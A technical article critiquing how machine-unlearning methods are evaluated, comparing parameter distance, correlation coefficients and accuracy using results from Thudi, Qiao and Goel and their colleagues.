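The first part of the argument by Thudi and colleagues is about outputs. For a fixed input, a neural network's output is a continuous function of its weights. So if the unlearned weights approach the retrained ones, the outputs on that input approach each other too. They also assume the networks are smooth, which means that near the retrained weights the output cannot change faster than some finite rate $K_x$. A finite dataset has a largest such rate $K$, so for every $x$ in it and for $w_u$ close enough to $w_r$,

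$$\lVert f_u(x) - f_r(x)\rVert_2 \le K\,\lVert w_u - w_r\rVert_2$$

Halving the parameter distance halves the largest possible difference in outputs. The dataset has to be finite because an infinite set of inputs might have no largest rate at which outputs change with the parameters. A small difference in outputs doesn't imply a small parameter distance, since reordering a network's hidden units changes its list of weights without changing its outputs.

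This is a good reason to want a small distance, but how small it needs to be depends on $K$, which is usually unknown and can be very large. For a linear model, $K$ is the length of the longest input. With inputs of length 10, a distance of 0.21 would allow the model's scores to differ by up to 2.1, which could overturn a fairly confident prediction. The actual difference would probably be much smaller, but the bound doesn't guarantee that. Even a tiny change in scores can flip a label when two labels are nearly tied. The bound is therefore consistent with the two networks Goel and colleagues constructed, which have nearly identical weights but make different mistakes.

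### What it implies for distributions of weights

The second part of the argument is about distributions, which exact unlearning requires to be equal. Thudi and colleagues fix the initial weights, delete a single example and use batches of one example each. The order $\pi$ in which the examples arrive then determines a training run, apart from small numerical noise. Removing the deleted example from $\pi$, and leaving everything else in place, gives the order $\pi'$ for a paired retraining. The final weights are

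$$\text{unlearned: } w_\pi + u_\pi + g \qquad\qquad \text{retrained: } w_{\pi'} + g'$$

where $w_\pi$ and $w_{\pi'}$ are the weights that noiseless training would give, $u_\pi$ is the unlearning edit, and $g$ and $g'$ are random noise with the same distribution.

For each order, the unlearned and retrained weights therefore have probability densities of exactly the same shape, with one shifted relative to the other. The length of the shift is the verification error for that order without the noise, $\lVert w_\pi + u_\pi - w_{\pi'}\rVert_2$. If the density is never steeper than some slope $L$, the shift can change its height at any point by at most $L$ times that length. Averaging over all possible orders gives

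$$\big|p_u(w) - p_r(w)\big| \le L\,\bar v \quad \text{for every } w$$

where $p_u$ and $p_r$ are the overall densities of unlearned and retrained weights, and $\bar v$ is the average verification error. This also bounds the difference between the densities in every $L^p$ norm with $p$ above 1, a family of measures that add up the difference over all possible weights. That is the sense in which verification error covers other weight-based metrics. Every term in the average comes from a paired run, so a distance to an unpaired retrained model is not the quantity in this bound.

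The assumptions are fairly restrictive. The result assumes a batch size of one, but practical training uses larger batches. It also assumes the noise is the same in the original training and the retraining, even though retraining takes one step fewer per pass through the data. This seems reasonable for a large dataset. The most limiting condition is that the edit $u_\pi$ may depend only on the initial weights and the data order. The result therefore does not cover fine-tuning or gradient ascent, which both compute gradients at the final weights, and those weights depend on the noise. Thudi and colleagues designed a method that meets this condition. It multiplies the deleted example's gradient at the initial weights by the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, then adds the result to the final weights.

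The bound is also weak unless the distance is tiny. Suppose each weight has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The bound $L\bar v$ reaches the highest value that either density can take when $\bar v$ is about $1.65\sigma$, so it rules nothing out at larger distances. For the bound to be useful, the distance across the whole model would have to be about as small as the numerical noise in a single weight. Thudi and colleagues say that their assumptions do not allow a strict guarantee of the kind differential privacy gives.

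Verification error does not track every measure of privacy. One experiment used 27 sets of original, unlearned and retrained image classifiers. In each set, one example was deleted by adding back the training updates that had involved it. The correlation between verification error and a membership inference score for the deleted example was −0.29 on CIFAR-10 and −0.02 on CIFAR-100, so models closer to their retrained counterparts were not reliably harder to attack.

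### A method built to shrink the distance

Qiao and colleagues designed their Hessian-free method around the gap between two paired runs. Let $\Delta_t$ be the weights of the retraining run after $t$ steps minus those of the original run. The runs share their initial weights, so $\Delta_0 = 0$, and after the last step the gap is the exact parameter change. Suppose that only one example, $u$, is to be deleted. At a step whose batch does not contain $u$, both runs compute gradients on the same examples but at slightly different weights. To a first approximation the gradients differ by $H_t\Delta_t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss on that batch, so

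$$\Delta_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta H_t)\,\Delta_t$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\eta$ is the learning rate. At a step whose batch does contain $u$, the original run also moves in response to $u$ and the retraining run does not. This adds a new term to the gap:

$$\Delta_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta H_t)\,\Delta_t + \frac{\eta}{|B_t|}\nabla \ell(w_t; u)$$

where $\ell(w_t;u)$ is the loss on $u$ and $|B_t|$ is the original batch size.

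For a single weight with a learning rate of 0.05 and a curvature of 2, each later step multiplies the gap by $1 - 0.05 \times 2 = 0.9$. After 20 steps, about 12% of the example's original effect remains. In directions where the loss is flat, the effect does not shrink. If the learning rate is 0.3 and the curvature is 8, the factor is −1.4, so the gap grows at every step.

Applying the two rules from the first step to the last gives an estimate of the exact parameter change:

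$$a_u = \sum_{t:\,u\in B_t}\Big[\prod_{s>t}(I - \eta H_s)\Big]\frac{\eta}{|B_t|}\nabla \ell(w_t; u)$$

with the latest steps on the left of the product. For a network with 11 million weights, a full Hessian would have more than 100 trillion entries. The formula only ever multiplies a Hessian by a vector, however, and software can do that directly for roughly the cost of computing a gradient.

The method calculates and stores one such vector for every training example. To delete one or more examples, it adds their vectors to the weights. For several examples, the sum is only an approximation, because the vectors don't account for how the deleted examples affected one another's gradients. Deletion takes milliseconds, but the vectors can require a lot of storage. A vector for ResNet-18 takes up about 0.043 gigabytes, so storing one for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would require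 roughly 2 terabytes.

### The MNIST distances

Qiao and colleagues compared their method with two older ones. The Newton step approximates the loss on the retained data by a quadratic and moves the parameters to the quadratic's minimum. The infinitesimal jackknife takes a similar step but uses the Hessian for the full dataset, which can be computed before any deletion request. Both older methods assume that the original model has reached the minimum of its loss.

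They trained a logistic regression with 7,850 weights and a small convolutional network with 21,840 on 1,000 images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They then deleted between 1% and 30% of the images and averaged the results over seven seeds. At 30%, the distances to the paired retrained model were:

| Model | Method | Distance | RMS per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Hessian-free | 0.210 | 0.0024 |
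| Logistic regression | Newton step | 0.247 | 0.0028 |
| Logistic regression | Infinitesimal jackknife | 0.247 | 0.0028 |
| Convolutional network | Hessian-free | 0.90 | 0.0061 |

For logistic regression, the Hessian-free method's distance is 15% smaller than those of the two older methods. The choice of reference probably contributes to this modest advantage. The older methods are designed to find the minimum of the retained loss, but the reference is the point where one retraining run stopped. The Hessian-free method follows that run batch by batch.

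The older methods' distances also agree to within 0.000003, which is odd. At this deletion rate the Newton step divides by the 700 retained images and the infinitesimal jackknife by all 1,000, so their edits should differ noticeably in length. Both edits may have been very short, which would explain the agreement and mean that 0.247 is close to the unedited distance. Qiao and colleagues do not report the unedited distance for logistic regression, so this is a guess.

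The Hessian-free method's advantage is much clearer for the convolutional network, whose loss is not convex. At 20% deletion, the distance was 0.68 for the Hessian-free method, 1.78 for the Newton step and 3.12 for the infinitesimal jackknife. The Hessian-free method also did better on the other measure, a correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss.

The results depend heavily on the learning rate. In a single-seed test at 30% deletion, raising the rate from 0.005 to 0.1 increased the distance from 0.128 to 0.217 for logistic regression and from 0.084 to 2.72 for the convolutional network. At 0.3 the method failed, with distances of 40.6 and 2,455. Qiao and colleagues conclude that smaller steps bring the unlearned model closer to the retrained one. This holds for raw distance, but over a fixed number of passes through the data, smaller steps also limit how far apart the original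 and retrained models can move. Some of the improvement might therefore appear even without unlearning, and only dividing by the unedited model's distance would show how much.

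## What correlation measures compare

Qiao and colleagues report a correlation alongside their distances on MNIST, and they name the two together as their main measure of forgetting completeness. A correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together, so its meaning depends on what goes into the lists. At least three different comparisons between unlearning and retraining can pass for a "correlation with retraining":

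| Comparison | One pair of numbers | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss changes | The change in loss after unlearning, and after retraining | One per deletion or per example |
| Lengths | The length of the approximate parameter change, and of the exact one | One per deletion |
| Directions | The change in one weight after unlearning, and after retraining | One per weight |

Only the direction measure compares the parameter changes weight by weight, so an edit can score well on loss changes or lengths while moving the weights in quite the wrong direction.

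### Pearson, Spearman and cosine

Suppose unlearning changes some quantity by $p_1,\dots,p_n$ and retraining changes it by $q_1,\dots,q_n$. Pearson's coefficient is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)(q_i - \bar q)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (q_i - \bar q)^2}}$$

where $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ are the averages. It runs from −1 to 1 and reaches 1 only when the pairs lie exactly on a rising straight line. Spearman's coefficient applies the same formula to the ranks of the numbers, so it reaches 1 whenever both lists are in the same order. Without ties it simplifies to

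$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the ranks of $p_i$ and $q_i$.

Cosine similarity is Pearson's formula without the subtraction of averages. For the approximate parameter change $a$ and the exact change $\Delta$,

$$\cos\theta = \frac{a\cdot\Delta}{\lVert a\rVert_2\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_2}$$

where $a\cdot\Delta$ is the sum of the products of matching entries and $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors.

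None of these measures checks that the numbers are equal. Suppose every $p_i$ equals $b\,q_i + c$, with $b$ above zero. Then $p_i - \bar p = b\,(q_i - \bar q)$. The constant $c$ has disappeared, $b$ cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction, and $r$ is exactly 1. Here are two edits for which that happens:

| Image | Loss change, retraining | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | −0.3 |
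| 2 | 0.4 | 0.04 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.12 | 0.7 |

Both edits have Pearson and Spearman correlations of 1, even though edit A produces only a tenth of the effect of retraining, and edit B makes the model more confident about the first two images when retraining made it less confident. The cosine between the lists is also 1 for edit A, but it is 0.73 for edit B because a constant offset changes the cosine. Reporting the slope and intercept of the line through the pairs, which should be 1 and 0, along with the correlation would reveal both failures.

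Some unlearning papers use Pearson's coefficient for purposes other than comparing a model with a retrained one. *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* (Thakur, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) correlates the features of two training examples. If the examples are similar, the method rescales the edit that removed one to remove the other, which avoids a compute-intensive calculation. The derivation treats the correlation as the ratio between the two examples' gradients. This depends on the features having a common scale, because doubling every feature of one example would leave the correlation unchanged but would generally change that example's gradient. A high correlation here is evidence that the two examples are alike, not that the edited model is like a retrained one.

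### The loss changes behind the published coefficients

Qiao and colleagues introduce their coefficients as a measure of the correlation between the approximate and exact parameter changes. What they calculate is a correlation between loss changes. They first convert each parameter change into the change it causes in the loss on the forget set:

$$p = \ell(w_u) - \ell(w_o) \qquad\qquad q = \ell(w_r) - \ell(w_o)$$

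where $w_o$, $w_u$ and $w_r$ are again the original, unlearned and retrained weights. For their Hessian-free method, which estimates the gap between two training runs step by step, the coefficients after deleting 30% of 1,000 MNIST images were:

| Model | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Convolutional network | 0.74 | 0.80 |

The square of Pearson's coefficient is the share of the variation in one list that is explained by a straight line fitted to the pairs. That share is about 92% for logistic regression and 55% for the convolutional network. The network's Spearman coefficient is higher than its Pearson coefficient, which suggests that the method gets the order of the loss changes right more reliably than their relative sizes, though a few extreme values could produce the same pattern.

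Qiao and colleagues describe the correlation with retraining as non-significant for the Newton step and the infinitesimal jackknife on the convolutional network. They explain this with their plot of the edits' lengths, in which the older methods get the length about right for some deletions but not for others. They don't calculate a coefficient from the plot, but it helps explain the weak correlations, since edits with unreliable lengths will usually produce unreliable loss changes too.

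Qiao and colleagues do not say what counts as one pair, and the meaning of 0.74 depends on it. They average over seven random seeds and show the smallest and largest values as error bars, so each seed must have produced its own coefficient. That rules out treating each whole deletion as one pair, because the seven seeds would then supply only seven pairs and a single coefficient. Most likely, each forgotten image supplies one pair, which would make 300 pairs at 30% deletion and only 10 at 1%.

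On that reading, each coefficient describes one unlearned model and one retrained model. A high value means that the images whose loss rose most after retraining also tended to have the largest rises after unlearning. It would not show that the method can predict which deletions change a model most, because that requires a separate retraining for every pair. The evidence is also limited to small models, since Qiao and colleagues report distances but no correlations for the 11-million-weight ResNet-18.

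### Direction, length and distance

The cosine compares the parameter changes themselves, but it still can't replace the distance. Suppose the exact change is (3, 4), which has length 5:

| Approximate change | Its length | Cosine | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | undefined | 5 |
| (1.5, 2) | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 0.6 | 4.47 |
| (−3, −4) | 5 | −1 | 10 |

The edit (1.5, 2) points in exactly the right direction but removes only half the distance. The edit (5, 0) has the right length but removes only about a tenth of the distance. The edit (−3, −4) also has the right length, but it doubles the distance.

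Expanding the square of the distance shows how these quantities fit together:

$$\lVert\Delta - a\rVert_2^2 = (\Delta - a)\cdot(\Delta - a) = \lVert\Delta\rVert_2^2 + \lVert a\rVert_2^2 - 2\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_2\,\lVert a\rVert_2\cos\theta$$

For (5, 0) this gives $25 + 25 - 2\times5\times5\times0.6 = 20$, and the square root of 20 is about 4.47. The two lengths and the cosine together determine the distance, but neither the lengths nor the cosine is enough alone.

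The identity also shows when an edit helps. An edit brings the model closer to the retrained one only if its length is above zero and below $2\lVert\Delta\rVert_2\cos\theta$. The best length in a given direction is half that limit, and even then a distance of $\lVert\Delta\rVert_2\sin\theta$ is left over. So for any edit with a positive cosine,

$$\frac{\lVert w_u - w_r\rVert_2}{\lVert w_o - w_r\rVert_2} \ge \sqrt{1-\cos^2\theta}$$

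The left side is the remaining distance as a fraction of the unedited distance. At a cosine of 0.6, at least 80% of the unedited distance remains. At least 44% remains at 0.9, and at least 14% at 0.99. The remaining error can therefore be fairly large even when the cosine is very high.

One could also calculate Pearson's coefficient across the weights, which means subtracting the average change from each vector before taking the cosine. With two weights this is useless, because the result can only be 1 or −1. The edit (5, 0) scores −1 even though its cosine is 0.6. In a network with millions of weights, the average change is probably close to zero and the two measures should nearly agree, but Pearson's coefficient is still unaffected by adding a constant to every weight. Adding 0.001 to every weight after a perfect edit to a network with 11 million weights leaves the coefficient at 1 but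 raises the distance to the retrained model from 0 to 3.3, which is more than the 2.21 that Qiao and colleagues measured for ordinary fine-tuning.

### What unlearning took from influence functions

Qiao and colleagues justify their two measures partly by pointing to research on influence functions, where both are common. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took this classic technique from robust statistics and used it to find the training examples most responsible for a model's prediction. The idea is to ask how the trained weights would shift if one example $z$ counted slightly more. Give it a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ in the training loss:

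$$\hat w_\varepsilon = \arg\min_w \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(w; z_i) + \varepsilon\,\ell(w; z)$$

At the original minimum $\hat w$, the gradient of the average loss is zero. The extra term adds a gradient of $\varepsilon\nabla\ell(\hat w; z)$, and the weights have to move until the rest of the loss pushes back equally hard. For a small move, that push is the Hessian $H$ times the move, so

$$\hat w_\varepsilon - \hat w \approx -\varepsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla\ell(\hat w; z)$$

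*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) presents the same result in derivative form. Each example normally has weight $1/n$ in the average, so deleting one means setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$. The estimated parameter change is then $\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla\ell(\hat w; z)$, which is the infinitesimal jackknife's edit for a single example.

Multiplying this by the gradient of the loss on some other example $z'$ gives a predicted loss change:

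$$p = \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\ell(\hat w; z')^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\hat w; z)$$

Apart from the factor of $-1/n$, this is the formula for one example's influence on another in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017). To check such predictions, a researcher deletes an example, retrains the model, records the actual change in loss, and repeats this for other examples. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes summarises the result.

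Correlation suits Koh and Liang's purposes well. They wanted to identify influential examples, debug models and find errors in datasets, and halving every influence estimate doesn't change how the examples rank. But an unlearning method adds the estimated change to the weights, so if the estimate is half the true change, the model remains at half its original distance from the retrained model.

A good test case is the average of $n$ numbers, which minimizes the loss $\tfrac12(w-x)^2$ averaged over those numbers. The Hessian is 1, and the gradient for each number is the average minus that number. Deleting $r$ of the numbers changes the average, and the influence estimate of that change is $1 - r/n$ times its true size. For a 30% deletion, the estimate is always 70% of the true change. Across many different deletions of that size, the correlation between estimated and actual changes is therefore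 1, even though every edited average is still 30% as far from the retrained average as the unedited one was. The Newton step is exact here because it uses only the retained numbers.

*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) studies the effect of deleting many examples together. Removing a group can move the best weights a long way, so an estimate based on an infinitesimal change can be inaccurate. This concern applies to an unlearning experiment that deletes 30% of the training data at once. The paper adds second-order terms to the estimate, which for linear models improved its correlation with the true influence across groups of different sizes and types.

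Influence estimates can also be unreliable for deep networks. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested them on datasets ranging from Iris, a small table of flower measurements, to ImageNet. The estimates were fairly accurate for small convolutional networks but often wrong for very deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50, and highly imprecise on ImageNet. Their quality depended strongly on the network's depth and width, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and the approximations in the calculation. It also depended on the choice of test examples, so a single correlation coefficient may partly reflect that choice.

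Qiao and colleagues cite this work as a precedent for the older methods' failure on their convolutional network. They also follow its suggestion to add a small damping term, here 0.01, to make the Hessian invertible. The precedent fits imperfectly, because small convolutional networks were the ones where influence estimates did fairly well. Qiao and colleagues deleted up to 300 images at once, from a network trained for only 20 passes through the data. Group size and unfinished training may explain more of the failure than the network's depth.

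A low correlation can also come from the test itself. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) considered the cause of the fragility unclear and went back over the earlier experiments. They began with models that satisfy the convexity assumptions and examined the metrics and procedures researchers use to validate influence functions.

The definition of an influence function gives one reason to expect its estimates to differ from the results of retraining. The function approximates how an existing minimum shifts when an example's weight changes slightly. Retraining removes the example altogether, starts again from the initial weights and stops after a fixed number of steps, possibly near a different minimum. An estimate could be accurate about the shift and still correlate poorly with the results of retraining. Someone explaining a prediction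 might reasonably choose to study that shift, but in unlearning the retrained model is the reference, so a poor match counts against the method whatever the reason.

### Misleadingly high correlations

Small samples are the simplest problem. If seven independent pairs have a Pearson coefficient of 0.74, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.96. For the same coefficient, it runs from 0.21 to 0.93 with 10 pairs and from 0.68 to 0.79 with 300. If the pairs are images from a single deletion, even the interval for 300 is too narrow to apply to other deletions, because all 300 pairs come from the same unlearned model and the same retrained model.

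A single outlier can also dominate Pearson's coefficient. The four pairs (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) have a correlation of zero. Adding (10, 10) raises it to 0.95. Spearman's coefficient uses only the outlier's rank, so it is less sensitive, but it still rises from zero to 0.56.

Mixing deletions of different sizes can also produce a high score, because larger deletions tend to produce larger changes under both unlearning and retraining. Suppose the predicted and actual changes are (1, 2) and (2, 1) for two small deletions, and (10, 11) and (11, 10) for two large ones. The method gets the order wrong within each size, so the correlation there is −1, but over all four deletions it is 0.98. Qiao and colleagues avoid this by calculating a separate coefficient for each deletion rate.

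Something similar can happen among the images in one deletion. A badly written 7 that looks like a 1 is hard to classify, so its loss may rise sharply when a model is retrained without it, and also after almost any edit that damages the model. Both loss changes also subtract the same original loss, which creates some correlation by itself. If the losses of the original, unlearned and retrained models were unrelated and equally variable, the two loss changes would still have a correlation of 0.5. The weak results for the older methods suggest that these effects are not enough to produce a high score on the convolutional network. Calculating the coefficient for a random edit of the same length would be a more direct control.

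The correlation can also be low when the edit is good. If retraining changes the loss on every image by nearly the same amount, there is hardly any variation to match, and small errors can scramble the order of the images. This is most likely for small deletions, where the exact parameter change is small.

The most basic limitation is that a loss change reduces a whole vector to one number. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss on an example at the original weights, then for a small edit

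$$\ell(w_o + a) - \ell(w_o) \approx g\cdot a$$

Only the part of the edit along $g$ affects the result. If $g$ is (1, 0), the exact change (3, 4) and the edit (3, −4) both give a loss change of 3, although they are 8 apart. More examples help because their gradients point in different directions, but 300 forgotten images give at most 300 directions, and the convolutional network has 21,840 weights. Under this approximation, an edit could be wrong in more than 21,000 other directions and still give the right loss change on every forgotten image.

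## When accuracy and parameter distance disagree

Qiao and colleagues measured accuracy and parameter distance in three experiments on ResNet-18, and the two measures rank the unlearning methods differently. They deleted 50 randomly chosen training examples from each of three datasets: CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images; LFW, from which they used 984 photographs to recognise 29 people; and CelebA, from which they used 10,000 faces to classify by gender.

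The Newton step and the infinitesimal jackknife need a Hessian that is too large to store for this network, so the comparison is with fine-tuning and NegGrad. Fine-tuning ran for ten passes through the retain set on CIFAR-10 and LFW and for two on CelebA. NegGrad made a single pass through the forget set, one or two images at a time. Qiao and colleagues adjusted both baselines until their accuracy on the forget set approached the retrained model's. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

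| Model | Test accuracy | Retain error | Forget error | Distance to retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 79.63% | 16.19% | 24% | – |
| Fine-tuned | 79.34% | 15.92% | 22% | 2.21 |
| NegGrad | 40.61% | 59.15% | 70% | 0.11 |
| Hessian-free | 79.62% | 16.15% | 22% | 0.06 |

With 50 forgotten images, the gap between 22% and 24% is one image, well within sampling error. NegGrad missed its target by a long way, with 35 images wrong against the retrained model's 12. The other two datasets gave these results:

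| Dataset | Model | Test accuracy | Retain error | Forget error | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | Retrained | 80.89% | 4.07% | 26% | – |
| LFW | Fine-tuned | 76.02% | 8.99% | 4% | 0.52 |
| LFW | NegGrad | 63.01% | 15.63% | 20% | 0.48 |
| LFW | Hessian-free | 71.92% | 14.91% | 22% | 0.33 |
| CelebA | Retrained | 95.72% | 1.20% | 4% | – |
| CelebA | Fine-tuned | 95.78% | 1.07% | 4% | 2.36 |
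| CelebA | NegGrad | 37.95% | 58.12% | 60% | 1.13 |
| CelebA | Hessian-free | 95.57% | 1.12% | 2% | 0.29 |

On CelebA, where there are only two possible answers, NegGrad's accuracy is below the 50% expected from random guessing. On LFW, the Hessian-free model is closest to the retrained model in weights but has lower test accuracy than the fine-tuned model.

### What the fine-tuned models show

Qiao and colleagues conclude that a small difference in accuracy does not show that two models are indistinguishable. On CelebA, for example, the fine-tuned model has the same forget error as the retrained model and nearly the same test accuracy, but it is eight times as far from the retrained model as the Hessian-free model is. On CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned model is 37 times as far.

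The distance of 2.21 is not enough to conclude that the fine-tuned model still remembers the 50 images, because its extra training might explain the gap. The retrained model had 40 passes through its data, while the fine-tuned model had 40 plus another ten. Ten more passes through the retain set would also move the retrained model's weights, perhaps by a similar amount, even though it has never seen the forgotten images. Qiao and colleagues did not run this control. They also did not train a second retrained model with another seed, which could easily have ended up more than 2.21 from the first.

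Across the three datasets, fine-tuning's distance rises with the amount of extra training. A rough measure of that amount is the number of extra steps, which follows from the dataset and batch sizes, multiplied by the learning rate:

| Dataset | Extra steps | Learning rate | Steps × rate | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | 240 | 0.004 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,960 | 0.001 | 1.96 | 2.21 |
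| CelebA | 312 | 0.01 | 3.12 | 2.36 |

The fine-tuned model shows the strongest evidence of remembering on LFW, the dataset where its distance to the retrained model is smallest. It misclassified only 2 of the 50 photographs it was meant to forget, while the retrained model misclassified 13. That difference is too large to be explained by which 50 photographs were in the forget set. Three datasets with different training settings can't establish a pattern, but they don't support using fine-tuning's distance as a measure of how much the model remembers.

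### How far away the original model was

None of these tables gives the original model's distance to the retrained model. Qiao and colleagues plot the length of the exact parameter change only for their small convolutional network. The omission matters most on CIFAR-10, where the 50 images are 0.1% of the data and even an unedited model might score well.

Each image appears in one batch per pass, so leaving out 50 images for 40 passes removes 2,000 contributions to the weights. Each contribution is the image's gradient multiplied by 0.001/256, the learning rate divided by the batch size. If every gradient had length 10 and pointed in the same direction, the contributions would add up to about 0.08. Later steps can shrink or amplify that, but the exact parameter change is probably a small fraction of a unit.

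NegGrad allows a tighter estimate. Qiao and colleagues capped gradients at 10 in these experiments. If the cap applied to the length of each NegGrad gradient, and NegGrad took plain gradient steps, then it cannot have moved farther than the number of steps times the learning rate times 10. On CIFAR-10 that is

$$25 \times 0.00005 \times 10 = 0.0125$$

The NegGrad model ended 0.11 from the retrained model and at most 0.0125 from the original. The original must therefore have been between about 0.10 and 0.12 from the retrained model. The same reasoning works for the other datasets:

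| Dataset | NegGrad's largest possible move | Implied unedited distance | Fine-tuned ratio | Hessian-free ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0125 | 0.10–0.12 | about 20 | 0.5–0.6 |
| LFW | 0.002 | 0.48 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| CelebA | 0.25 | 0.88–1.38 | 1.7–2.7 | 0.2–0.3 |

A ratio below 1 is an improvement on leaving the model alone. The Hessian-free method has a ratio below 1 on all three datasets, while fine-tuning doesn't on any of them. However, the Hessian-free method's 0.06 on CIFAR-10 is less impressive compared with 0.11 than with 2.21.

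An unedited CIFAR-10 model would probably have had an error near 16% on the 50 images to be forgotten, like its error on the other training images. That is 8 wrong, compared with 12 for the retrained model, and sampling error could easily explain the difference. So on this dataset, a model that had forgotten nothing could have come close to the retrained model on test accuracy, forget accuracy and parameter distance. Deleting more images, or images the model had clearly memorised, would make a harder test.

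### Why small changes can do more damage than large ones

NegGrad's results point the opposite way from fine-tuning's. On CIFAR-10, the NegGrad model is 20 times closer to the retrained model than the fine-tuned one is, but it classifies fewer than half the test images correctly. Qiao and colleagues cite NegGrad's short distances as further evidence that accuracy is a poor guide. But the same results are at least as good an argument against relying on distance, because they show that a model can have weights close to the retrained model's and still perform badly.

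The loss reacts to some changes in the weights much more than to others. Let $e = w_u - w_r$ be the difference between the unlearned and retrained weights. Close to the retrained model, the loss is approximately quadratic:

$$L(w_r + e) \approx L(w_r) + \nabla L(w_r)\cdot e + \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^\top H e$$

where $H$ is the Hessian at the retrained weights. If retraining has nearly minimised the loss, the gradient is close to zero and the last term matters most. One can always choose perpendicular axes, the eigenvectors of $H$, along which the curvature acts separately. The last term is then a weighted sum:

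$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,e^\top H e = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i e_i^2 \qquad\qquad \lVert e\rVert_2^2 = \sum_i e_i^2$$

Here $e_i$ is the error and $\lambda_i$ the curvature along axis $i$. The loss weights each squared error by $\lambda_i$, while the parameter distance weights them all equally.

Suppose one model is off by 0.1 along an axis with curvature 1,000, and another is off by 2 along an axis with curvature 0.01:

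$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 1000\times 0.1^2 = 5 \qquad\qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.01\times 2^2 = 0.02$$

The second model is 20 times farther away, but its loss rises by only 1/250 as much. Guessing at random among ten classes gives a cross-entropy loss of 2.3, so a rise of 5 puts the loss well above that level, while a rise of 0.02 is hardly noticeable.

Real networks have curvatures this uneven. Qiao and colleagues cite findings that most of a network's Hessian eigenvalues approach zero by the end of training, while a few remain large. They also cite evidence that training succeeds only when the largest curvature times the learning rate stays at about 2 or below. At the CIFAR-10 learning rate of 0.001, that allows curvatures up to about 2,000.

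Each training step multiplies the error along an axis by $1 - \eta\lambda$, as it does the gap between two paired runs. At a curvature of 1,000 and a learning rate of 0.001, this factor is zero, so one step removes the error. At a curvature of 0.01, the factor is 0.99999, and more than 92% of the error remains after all 7,840 steps of the CIFAR-10 training run. Two models that have both trained on the retain set will therefore tend to be close along the steep axes and differ mainly along the flat ones. This is a plausible explanation for the fine-tuned model. A move of 2.21 would raise the loss by only 0.01 if the average curvature along it were about 0.004.

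Gradient ascent instead multiplies the deviation along an axis by $1 + \eta\lambda$, so the deviation grows fastest where the loss curves most sharply. At NegGrad's CelebA learning rate of $\eta = 0.0005$ and a curvature of $\lambda = 200$, about the highest at which CelebA training would stay stable, the deviation grows by 10% per step. Over 50 steps it would grow by a factor of 117, but the cap on gradients eventually slows it down.

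### Whether curvature explains NegGrad's collapse

Curvature can explain the CelebA result. NegGrad could have moved the weights by up to 0.25 there, and a move of that length along an axis with curvature 200 adds 6.25 to the loss.

The CIFAR-10 result is harder to explain. If NegGrad moved the parameters by at most 0.0125, the quadratic term adds only 0.16 to the loss, even along an axis with curvature 2,000. The gradient term could add another 0.13 if the average gradient on the retain set were as large as the cap. A total rise of 0.29 seems too small to take retain error from about 16% to 59%.

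Batch normalisation may also explain the disagreement. ResNet-18 normally includes it, and it rescales the signals inside the network using stored averages. Gradient steps do not change these averages, but every training batch updates them unless they are frozen. Under the usual settings, NegGrad's 25 batches of two images would replace about 93% of each average with statistics from those few images. That could ruin the predictions while barely changing the weights, and a distance computed only from the weights would not detect this. Qiao and colleagues do not discuss these averages, so this is a guess. One could test it by recalculating the averages on the retain set and measuring accuracy again.

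On LFW, NegGrad could have moved the weights by only 0.002, and its accuracy may be close to the original model's. Qiao and colleagues describe training on this dataset as unstable, so the original model may have been worse than the retrained one before any edit. They attribute the Hessian-free model's weak LFW result to their method's sensitivity to unstable training, but without the original model's accuracy, one cannot tell how much the edit lowered accuracy.

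### Two networks with almost the same weights

Goel and colleagues proved that a small distance does not guarantee similar behaviour by constructing two nearly identical networks that behave differently. Both are linear networks, which multiply their input by one matrix after another. Their weights are $W_1$ and $W_2$, and $\alpha$ is the minority group's share of the population. Adversarial error, $R_{\text{adv}}$, is the chance that changing an input by at most a small length $\delta$ can make the network err. Unfairness, $\Gamma$, is the gap in accuracy between the majority and the minority.

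Theorem 1 by Goel and colleagues says that however small one makes $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$, there are two such networks for which all of the following hold:

- The weights are close: $\lVert W_1 - W_2\rVert \le \varepsilon$.
- The test errors differ by at most $\alpha$.
- The adversarial errors are far apart: $R_{\text{adv}}(W_2) \ge R_{\text{adv}}(W_1) + 1 - 2\alpha$.
- The unfairness is as different as possible: $\Gamma(W_2) = \Gamma(W_1) + 1$.

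(The published statement has the two networks the other way round in the line on robustness. The proof gives the version above.)

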